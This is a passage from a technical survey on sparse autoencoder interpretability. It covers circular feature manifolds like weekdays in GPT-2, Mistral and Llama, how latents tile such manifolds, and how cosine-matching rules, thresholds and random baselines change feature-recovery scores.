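Splitting and absorption make it harder to match features that each have a direction. A circular feature, such as the days of the week, has no single direction, so it has no obvious entry in a list of planted directions.

### One feature or two?

Any two features that fire together produce points in a plane, so we need a rule for telling a real two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose one. They look only at inputs on which the feature fires, and call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that pass either of two tests:

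- **Separability:** the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- **Mixture:** on some share of the inputs the feature lies in a lower-dimensional space, such as a line within the plane, and on the rest it stays off that line. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own axis and only one is present at a time.

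A feature that fails both tests under every rotation and shift is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle fail both. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are not independent, and this remains true however the axes are rotated. No line contains more than a negligible share of the data, because a line meets a circle in at most two points.

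Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, and is zero for independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right),$$

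where $f$ is the feature's value, $v$ and $c$ set the line, and $\epsilon$ sets the width of the band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Weekdays are a borderline case. If they occupy exactly seven points, a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data, so the feature is a mixture under the strict definition. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the softened test gives similar index values for seven evenly spaced points (0.29) and a continuous circle (0.22).

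### Finding circles among the latents

Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to fire on almost every input that contains the feature. A sparsity penalty instead favors using more latents that each fire on a small arc, an arrangement called tiling. Neighboring latents then point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues reasoned that clustering a dictionary by cosine similarity should group the latents of each circle together. They tested this on synthetic data with two known circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. The active latents of a 64-latent autoencoder lay almost exactly in one plane or the other, and clustering recovered both circles.

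They then sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone and plotted the result along the directions of greatest variance. One cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all the clusters by a combination of the two indices, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

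In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected roughly 2,000 clusters by hand and again found features for days and months, with "winter" falling between December and January. They found no other clearly irreducible feature and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

In the plots, the direction of greatest variance usually corresponded to the feature's intensity, which changed the radius of the circle. The whole shape was therefore closer to a cone, which matters for tiling.

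### Does the network use the circle?

A circle in a plot might play no part in the network's computation. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which require addition modulo seven, and a similar task with months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts correctly, even though it has the circles.

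For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a position on a circle. They moved that position to where a different day sits on the circle, replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

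Intervening on the plane found by clustering latents also worked. The measure is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with the plane from the latents and −2.58 with one fitted directly to the task. When the researchers reused both layer-8 maps at layer 6, the one from the latents still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03 and essentially stopped working. This is good evidence that clustering the latents found the right plane, although no single latent represents it.

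### Two axes and no right answer

Suppose an experimenter plants a circle and, because the answer key must consist of directions, lists the horizontal and vertical axes $e_1$ and $e_2$. Training produces four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. Each listed axis has a cosine of 1 with one of the latents, so with a threshold of 0.9, both features count as recovered. The experimenter could equally have listed the two diagonals, which describe the same circle. Each diagonal has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest latent, so neither would count. The score therefore depends on which axes are listed, even though the data and the dictionary are the same.

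With $n$ latents spaced evenly around the circle, neighbors are $2\pi/n$ apart, so no direction in the plane is more than $\pi/n$ from a latent. The worst cosine between a listed axis and its nearest latent is therefore $\cos(\pi/n)$. The table gives this value, along with the L1 penalty and the error for a circle of radius one. The L1 penalty is the average sum of strengths when the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly, which is $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$. The error is the average squared error when only the nearest latent fires.

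| Latents on the circle | Worst cosine with a listed axis | L1 cost, exact reconstruction | Error, one active latent | Latents left over after matching two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 | 0.182 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.050 | 6 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.006 | 22 |

As the number of latents $n$ dividing the circle grows, nearest matching approaches a perfect score wherever the axes lie. One-to-one matching also finds two excellent pairs, but it leaves $n-2$ latents unmatched, so a score that penalizes surplus latents steadily worsens. Adding more directions to the answer key doesn't solve the problem, because any particular number of directions is arbitrary for a circle.

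### When tiling displaces rarer features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how tiling a manifold (a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere) affects the rest of the dictionary. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle, and each latent fired on a shorter arc as the number of latents grew. Adding latents reduced the loss only slightly, as the table would suggest, but the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

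Adding latents to a circle can be worthwhile even if it lowers the loss only slightly, provided the circle is common enough. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and there are 16 spare latents. Using them to go from 8 to 24 latents on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.005 each time the circle appears. Using one for each of 16 missing features of strength 1 lowers it by about 0.9 each time one of those features appears. Tiling the circle is therefore better only if the circle is roughly 3,000 times as common as each missing feature. This could happen in a wide dictionary if the features still missing are very rare.

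Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a general model. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ fires, $n_i$ is its number of latents, $L_i$ is the loss it incurs with that many, and $N$ is the dictionary's width. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is enough for each and a second brings nothing. The best dictionary then covers the $N$ most common features.

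If the features are manifolds, extra latents keep helping. Suppose frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and losses fall as $L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent must save the same amount on every feature, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common features use a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features covered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times wider covers about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold,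 100 million latents covered 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$. They measured how fast firing rates fall with rank among the latents of two public dictionaries for Gemma 2, and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these dictionaries on the harmless side. Latents' firing rates also may not reflect those of features. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions had a $\beta$ of about 0.05, so with $\alpha$ in that range they would be on the harmful side.

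The strongest evidence against a serious problem comes from points whose distance from the origin varies, as it does for the weekday cone. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius range from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. The encoder probably explains why this differs from Dorrell's result that an ideal L1 dictionary gives every ray its own latent. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a straight boundary. On a circle of fixed radius, that boundary can cut off a short arc, but when the radius varies, it cuts off a long arc of the larger circles and misses the smaller ones. Dorrell's ideal dictionary has no such restriction. Michaud and colleagues' other architecture, JumpReLU, also uses straight boundaries. They did not test a TopK autoencoder, which can select by angle at any radius because it compares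 latents with each other.

They also looked for heavily tiled features by checking whether latents had near-duplicates. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries, at most about 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbors never fired. This argues only against very fine tiling, because neighboring latents on a circle cut into 24 pieces have a cosine of 0.966 and would not have been counted.

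### Shapes in Llama 3.1

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tests for tiling in a language model directly. Suppose a manifold lies in a subspace of $k$ dimensions. By the paper's definition, an autoencoder captures the manifold to precision $\varepsilon$ if some fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents satisfies

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j(x)\, w_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

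For a circle, $k$ is 2. This is a strict standard for latents that cannot have negative strengths, because two of them can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, which is less than half the plane. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with two latents on a circle, it used the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to shift the circle into the wedge. But if the circle is present on only some inputs, the offset remains on the others, and the latents have to fire to cancel it. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three latents in practice.

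Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways recovery can fall short. In shattering, each region of the manifold has its own latent, and few latents fire together. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions fire at each point, and the full group is often about ten times larger than $k$.

The first experiment used 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, planted in 128 dimensions, with four present in each sample. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active, and did worse with fewer or more. Even at their best, they can't have captured the shapes completely, because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, more than four latents can span. With more active latents, the representation became diluted.

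For Llama 3.1 8B, they collected activations for nine concepts: color, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. They trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the shape the chosen set could rebuild. On average, this amount leveled off only well beyond $k$ latents, so the autoencoders had represented the shapes, but not compactly.

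The firing patterns are more direct evidence of tiling. Along most of the shapes studied, latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges, and different latents dominated near different days of the week. The boundaries depended on the architecture, with TopK latents dividing the space by angle and L1 latents dividing it by straight lines. This difference fits the explanation above for why a varying radius stops ReLU latents from tiling.

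Years were less simple, because some latents carried information about the decade while others fired on a particular final digit. A latent for years ending in 7 doesn't cover a continuous stretch of the timeline, so part of this code looks more like two separate features, decade and final digit, than like tiles.

Other language models show tiling too, though not for every quantity. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to count characters to break lines at a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) that these counts lie on curved manifolds, which families of latents divide into ranges. They compare the latents to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same pattern in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation,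 table position and numeric magnitude. The pattern appeared when the model could read the quantity off the current token, but not when it had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning.

### Is a tiled circle recovered?

The latents arguably recover the circle as a group, because together they span its plane and reconstruct its points, and moving a point within that plane changes the model's answers. The group may also be more stable than its members. When Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders of different architectures, the individual decoder directions agreed poorly, but the latents' activations on a given manifold agreed strongly. We would expect this if the circle were real but the way an autoencoder divides it among latents were arbitrary.

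One argument that the dictionary hasn't recovered the circle is that no single latent corresponds to it, and the dictionary doesn't list which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues had to search thousands of clusters to find a few circles. Their grouping method may also miss some, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared grouping methods on colors, days and temperature, cosine similarity failed to group the right latents, while measures of which latents fire together did better. Adjusting a single latent also can't move the activation around the circle. Strengthening the Monday latent pushes the activation outward, and moving it to Tuesday requires weakening one latent while strengthening another.

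Spanning the plane is also a weak test. Four latents along the positive and negative axes can rebuild a circle, but they can equally rebuild a filled square made by two independent features. The circle differs from the square in how the latents' strengths vary together, which comparing directions doesn't measure. The case for answering yes therefore supports the claim that the dictionary has recovered the plane and the positions within it, but not that it has found the feature as a unit.

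Both cases assume that the feature is continuous, which is in dispute for weekdays. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation toward the next day. Bhalla and colleagues report that Llama's answers change smoothly as they move the activation from one day to another. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) instead found that behavior changed in steps as they moved along the circle, with seven stable places that matched the seven days. Neither times of day, nor uncertainty about the day, nor natural text filled the space between these places. A steep but smooth transition between days could fit both the smooth changes and the steps, but the findings about times of day are harder to reconcile.

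If weekdays are seven separate states, one-to-one matching has a sensible set of true features to match against, with one direction per day. A dictionary with one latent per day would then be correct rather than fragmented, although it would leave out the order of the days, which the addition task depends on. Matching by direction could still go wrong. If seven evenly spaced latents each point halfway between two adjacent days, each has a cosine of $\cos(\pi/7) \approx 0.901$ with both of those days. A threshold of 0.9 would count all seven days as recovered, even though every latent responds equally to two of them.

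## How does the matching rule change the score?

To turn a table of cosine similarities into a single score, an experimenter has to decide which latent to compare with which feature and how to score any that are left unmatched. The same dictionary can look nearly complete or half wrong depending on those decisions.

### The rules

Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between feature $i$ and latent $j$, with $N$ features and $m$ latents. Nearest matching can start from either side:

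$$S_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_j s_{ij}, \qquad S_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \max_i s_{ij}.$$

$S_{\text{feature}}$ is the MMCS that Conjecture's team used in 2022. $S_{\text{latent}}$ instead finds the nearest feature to each latent and averages over the latents.

One-to-one matching looks for the assignment $\pi$ with the highest total cosine that uses each feature and each latent at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every possibility. The average over the matched pairs is the mean correlation coefficient,

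$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)}\; \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}.$$

Greedy matching approximates the best assignment with less computation. It takes the pair with the highest cosine, removes both members, and repeats. An early choice can use up a latent that would have been better matched to another feature. Suppose latent 1 has cosines of 0.75 and 0.66 with two features, and latent 2 has cosines of 0.70 and 0. Greedy matching gives latent 1 to the first feature and leaves latent 2 for the second, for a total of 0.75. The opposite assignment totals 1.36. If no cosine is negative, the greedy total is always at least half the best total.

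Two features are mutual nearest neighbors when each is the other's closest match. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) chose this rule as the most conservative of three. The other two were nearest matching and greedy matching.

Any of these rules can also produce a count. For nearest matching, the share of features recovered at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$R_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\, \#\{\, i : \max_j s_{ij} \ge \tau \,\}.$$

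There is no standard threshold. Borobia and colleagues mainly use 0.7, while *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports counts at 0.90 and uses 0.95 as its criterion for recovery.

### One dictionary under every rule

Take three perpendicular features and four latents. Latents 1 and 2 each have a cosine of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0 with the other two features. Latent 3 points halfway between features 2 and 3, so it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Latent 4 is perpendicular to all three features.

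| Rule | Average | Matched at 0.7 | Matched at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest latent per feature | 0.77 | 3 of 3 features | 1 of 3 features |
| Nearest feature per latent | 0.63 | 3 of 4 latents | 2 of 4 latents |
| One-to-one, Hungarian | 0.54 | 2 of 3 features | 1 of 3 features |
| One-to-one, greedy | 0.54 | 2 of 3 features | 1 of 3 features |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | – | 2 of 3 features | 1 of 3 features |

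The nearest latents to the three features have cosines of 0.9, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.77. One-to-one matching can give latent 3 to only one of its two features. The other gets a latent with a cosine of 0, so the average is $(0.9 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.54$. (Where two candidates tie, the mutual rule keeps one of them.)

Matching each feature to its nearest latent hides three faults: features 2 and 3 share a latent, feature 1 has two, and latent 4 is useless. Removing latents 2 and 4 would leave the score at 0.77. Matching each latent to its nearest feature hides missing features, so four perfect copies of feature 1 would score 1. One-to-one matching reveals the shared latent, but it gives feature 3 a zero, the same score as a feature missing from the dictionary. It also leaves out the surplus latent, because there are more latents than features.

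Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a uniqueness score to catch duplicates. They find the nearest feature to each latent, count the distinct features, and divide by the number of latents. In the example, latents 1 and 2 both match feature 1, and latent 3 matches feature 2 or 3. Latent 4 is equally far from every feature, so its match depends on how the tie is broken. If it matches the one of features 2 and 3 that latent 3 didn't match, uniqueness is 0.75. Otherwise it is 0.5. Exact ties are rare in real data, but which feature is nearest to a useless latent still depends on luck.

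The threshold matters as much as the matching rule. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of about 0.707 with each, which just passes the common threshold of 0.7. An equal blend of three has a similarity of about 0.58 with each, so it fails.

### What to divide by

MCC divides by the size of the smaller of the two sets, so removing latents can raise a dictionary's score. Removing latents 2 and 4 from the example leaves two latents for three features and raises MCC from 0.54 to 0.80, even though the remaining latents are unchanged. Dividing by the number of features would keep the score at 0.54. Dividing by the size of the larger set would give the original dictionary 0.40, because surplus latents would then lower the score.

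On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 features, a dictionary with 4,096 latents could therefore reach an MCC of 1 while missing three quarters of the features. This is reasonable for comparing dictionaries of equal width, since none could recover more, but misleading when widths differ. Suppose a dictionary with 8,192 latents matches 6,000 features perfectly, and its other latents are matched to remaining features with a cosine of 0.15. Its MCC is 0.77, so it would rank below the narrower dictionary despite recovering almost 2,000 more features.

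The experimenter can also restrict which features count. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network with 32 features, 10 of which the network had dropped, and scored recovery on only the other 22. This is a fair test of the autoencoder, since it can't find features the network doesn't represent, but a perfect score then means recovering 22 of the 32 features.

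Dead latents, which never fire, raise the same problem for the average over latents. If latent 4 is dead and the experimenter leaves it out, that average rises from 0.63 to 0.84, and the other two averages don't change. Dead latents may not matter to someone who reads only the active ones, but they use up width.

Leaving dead latents out of the score can make an improvement look much larger than it is. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights and measured how many latents reappeared when they retrained with a different random seed. They counted a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine above 0.1. On the language model Pythia-70M, the share of alive latents that reappeared rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 latents active at a time, the penalty also cut the number of alive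 latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number that reappeared therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, which is less than double if the starting number was close to 330.

### Directions or firings?

The scores above compare decoder directions, which show what a latent adds to the reconstruction. An experimenter could instead compare encoder directions (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which largely determine when a latent fires. But a correct encoder direction may differ from the direction of the feature it detects. For example, if two features have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, an encoder direction that detects feature 1 without picking up feature 2 must be perpendicular to $d_2$, such as $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its cosine with $d_1$ is 0.8, so it would fail a threshold of 0.9.

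Firings can be compared directly. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ from two autoencoders as

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

which is the cosine between their lists of strengths over all inputs. It is 1 if the strengths are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.

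Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every input exactly. Either can be 1 while the other is 0. For example, suppose two dictionaries each split a feature into a latent for English text and a latent for French text, both pointing along the feature. The English latent in one dictionary and the French latent in the other never fire together, so their decoder similarity is 1 but their activation similarity is 0. The reverse happens when two perpendicular features always fire at equal strength and each dictionary has a separate latent for each feature. One dictionary's latent for the first feature and the other's latent for the second then fire identically but point in perpendicular directions.

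Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how removing each latent's contribution changes the network's output. If the output depends linearly on the activation, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. Latents that never fire together have an activation similarity of zero, so their causal similarity is also zero, however similar their directions are.

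Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature nearest in direction, then use the latent's firings to grade it as a detector of that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fires, and the F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose features 2 and 3 in the example are equally common, never occur together, and both activate latent 3. The latent then has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, whichever of the two it is paired with. In the absorption toy model described earlier, the general latent has a cosine of 1 with its feature but misses a fifth of the feature's firings, so its F1 is 0.89. The benchmark averages F1 over latents, so features with no matching latent don't lower the average.

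### How well does a random dictionary score?

A cosine only means something relative to what chance would produce. As noted earlier, the typical cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In many dimensions these cosines are roughly normally distributed around 0, so the chance that a random latent's cosine with a given feature exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random latents, the expected number above $t$ is then about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 gives the approximate cosine of the best one:

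$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}.$$

| Dimensions | Random latents | Approximate best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.48 |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.15 |
| 768 | 65,536 | 0.17 |

The formula slightly overestimates the average. For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the true average is closer to 0.35. Among Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 nearly random features in 768 dimensions, the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbor is about 0.15, while the formula gives 0.16.

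A wider dictionary scores higher by chance alone. In 100 dimensions, going from 100 latents to 3,200 raises the highest cosine expected by chance from about 0.30 to 0.40. One-to-one matching lowers this chance level only a little in a large dictionary, because a feature whose nearest latent is already matched usually has others almost as close. Taking absolute values of the cosines, as many scores do, raises the chance level as much as doubling the number of latents.

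Counts above a high threshold are unreliable in few dimensions but safer in many, because a random direction in 100 dimensions essentially never reaches 0.7. The autoencoders in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* had 128 latents in 8 dimensions, where the formula gives a value above 1 and no longer applies. An exact calculation shows that 128 random directions would recover about 11% of the features at that paper's threshold of 0.9, and about 99% at 0.7. The weakest autoencoder in the paper's comparison recovered 15%, hardly better than chance. The best recovered all 22 of the features that counted, too many to be due to chance.

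### Testing the metrics on constructed codes

In research on learned representations more broadly, MCC usually means the average correlation between the strengths of matched latents and features across samples, not the average cosine between their directions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 papers on two related methods for recovering hidden factors and found that 25 used MCC, 9 used $R^2$ and 2 used DCI.

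$R^2$ is the share of the variance in the features' strengths that a linear function of the latents' strengths can predict. DCI trains a predictor of each feature from all the latents and measures which latents the predictor relies on. Its disentanglement score, DCI-D, is 1 if each latent is important for at most one feature.

Joshi and colleagues didn't train any autoencoders. They wrote the latents' strengths directly as functions of the features' strengths, so any misleading score had to be the metric's fault. Their main types of code were:

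- rescaled copies of the features, or invertible nonlinear versions of them;
- linear mixtures of the features;
- copies of only some of the features;
- codes with more latents than features, in four forms: rescaled duplicates, nonlinear copies with extra mixed latents, linear mixtures, and features each spread over a separate group of latents;
- random noise unrelated to the features.

When the true features were correlated, linear mixtures of them could score almost as high on MCC as the features themselves. A latent that adds two equally variable features with correlation $\rho$ has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each, which is 0.71 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.97 when $\rho = 0.9$. In the experiments, MCC for mixed codes reached 0.97, and Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the correlation does. (If a latent instead subtracts one feature from the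 other, its correlation with each falls toward 0 as $\rho$ approaches 1, but few mixtures cancel so exactly.) DCI-D, by contrast, fell close to zero for any substantial mixing, so it couldn't distinguish a mixture that preserved all the information from noise.

When only one of ten independent features had a latent, MCC was still 1.0, because it averages only over matched pairs. $R^2$ fell to about 0.1, as it should. The paper's results for DCI-D differ, staying perfect in the overview figure but declining steadily in the detailed experiment. When the missing feature was the cube of one that remained, $R^2$ correctly stayed near 1, since the code had lost no information. But when the missing feature depended jointly on two others, the predictors failed to find the relationship, so the scores dropped even though the information was still there.

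Spreading each feature over a group of latents lowered MCC, although every feature could still be recovered from its group. For groups larger than two, Joshi and colleagues divided the feature's range into intervals and gave each interval its own latent. MCC fell from about 0.85 with 2 latents per feature to 0.65 with 10, while DCI-D correctly stayed near 1. But DCI-D also rose for linear mixtures, from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per feature to 0.80 with 10, although each latent was still a mixture.

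Rescaled duplicates didn't affect any of the three metrics. Joshi and colleagues count this as correct behavior, because the code hasn't lost a feature. But it also means the metrics can't be used to check whether each feature has exactly one latent.

$R^2$ has a different weakness, because a linear function can undo a linear mixture. In the dictionary of composed latents for colored shapes, the strength of "red" is the sum of the strengths of the red-square and red-circle latents, up to a constant, and the same holds for the other features. $R^2$ is therefore 1, even though no latent matches a feature. Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ when features are correlated, which makes sense for checking whether the latents contain information about the features, but not whether they separate the features.

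The chance calculation above also applies to random noise. A correlation over $n$ samples is the cosine between two lists of $n$ numbers after subtracting each list's average, so the best of $m$ random latents reaches a correlation of about $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$. Joshi and colleagues derive the same expression, up to a constant. They report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many latents as samples, and warn that MCC is unreliable once $m/n$ exceeds about 0.1.

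The ratio of latents to samples is a questionable guide, because the formula depends mainly on the number of samples. With half as many latents as samples, it gives 0.57 for 5 latents and 10 samples, but 0.04 for 5,000 latents and 10,000 samples. An experimenter with planted data can generate millions of samples, which removes most of the problem, but rare features remain vulnerable. A feature that fires on three of a million samples and a latent that fires on only one of those three have a correlation of about 0.58, if both fire at constant strength. Joshi and colleagues' other suggestion, to score a random code of the same size alongside the real one, is sound in either case.

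The experiments used constructed codes, so they show that the metrics can fail, but not how often trained autoencoders produce codes that cause these failures.

### When does the rule matter?

Nearest and one-to-one matching recover different numbers of features only if features have to share latents. If a latent has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with two features, both lie within an angle of $\arccos \tau$ from it. They are then at most twice that angle apart, so their cosine with each other is at least

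$$\cos(2 \arccos \tau) = 2\tau^2 - 1.$$

If no two features are this similar, each recovered feature has its own latent, and a one-to-one matching restricted to pairs above the threshold recovers the same number of features. The limit is a cosine of 0.62 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.28 for $\tau = 0.8$. For $\tau = 0.7$ it is just below zero, so even perpendicular features can share a latent, as in the worked example. The closest two of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.2, so on a benchmark like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, the two rules should give the same count at any threshold of 0.8 or above, though their averages can still differ.

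Trained dictionaries can contain much closer directions, so this guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between them. The rules still nearly agree when the dictionaries are equally wide. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match both encoder and decoder directions one-to-one, and counted 42% of the latents as shared. The figure hardly changed when they used each latent's nearest neighbor instead, because the algorithm had already chosen the nearest neighbor for most latents.

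Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same with 96 autoencoders of 16,384 latents trained on GPT-2. They preferred nearest matching because it is much cheaper and treats each latent separately. For each latent $w_i$ in one run, they estimated the probability of finding a counterpart in another run,

$$p_i = \Pr\Big(\max_j \cos(w_i, w'_j) \ge 0.7\Big),$$

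where $w'_j$ are the latents of the other run. The average was about 0.75. As a check, they repeated the matching one-to-one and compared the two sets of matched latents. The number of latents in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.978.

The rule probably made so little difference because most latents had either one obvious match or none, so any sensible rule would find the same pairs. Paulo and Belrose found two groups of latents, one with close counterparts and one with only distant ones. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

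This agreement doesn't carry over to dictionaries of very different widths. Matching a dictionary of 768 latents one-to-one with one of 98,304 leaves more than 99% of the wider dictionary's latents unmatched, while nearest matching can give every one of them a partner. The agreement also doesn't carry over to planted features if the latents are composed. Two runs that both learn "red square" will agree perfectly under either rule, even though neither has recovered "red" or "square" as a separate feature.

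### Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared between runs only if the encoder and decoder matchings, computed separately, pair it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this definition, only 30% of latents were shared between runs for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

Adding the encoder can change a result far more than switching between nearest and one-to-one matching. Jedryszek and Crook also trained autoencoders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with decoder directions of length one and encoders that started aligned with them. The table shows how two matching rules rank the same runs.

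| Weight penalty | Nearest decoder cosine above 0.7 | Shared, all latents | Shared, alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.28% | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| L2 | 42.88% | 12.54% | 22.50% |

The L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights, makes the runs look slightly less repeatable when judged by nearest decoder directions, but many times more repeatable when the encoder also has to agree. The stricter rule also requires one-to-one matching, so we can't tell from the table alone which requirement caused the difference. One-to-one matching made little difference in Paulo and Belrose's results, so the encoder is the likelier cause.

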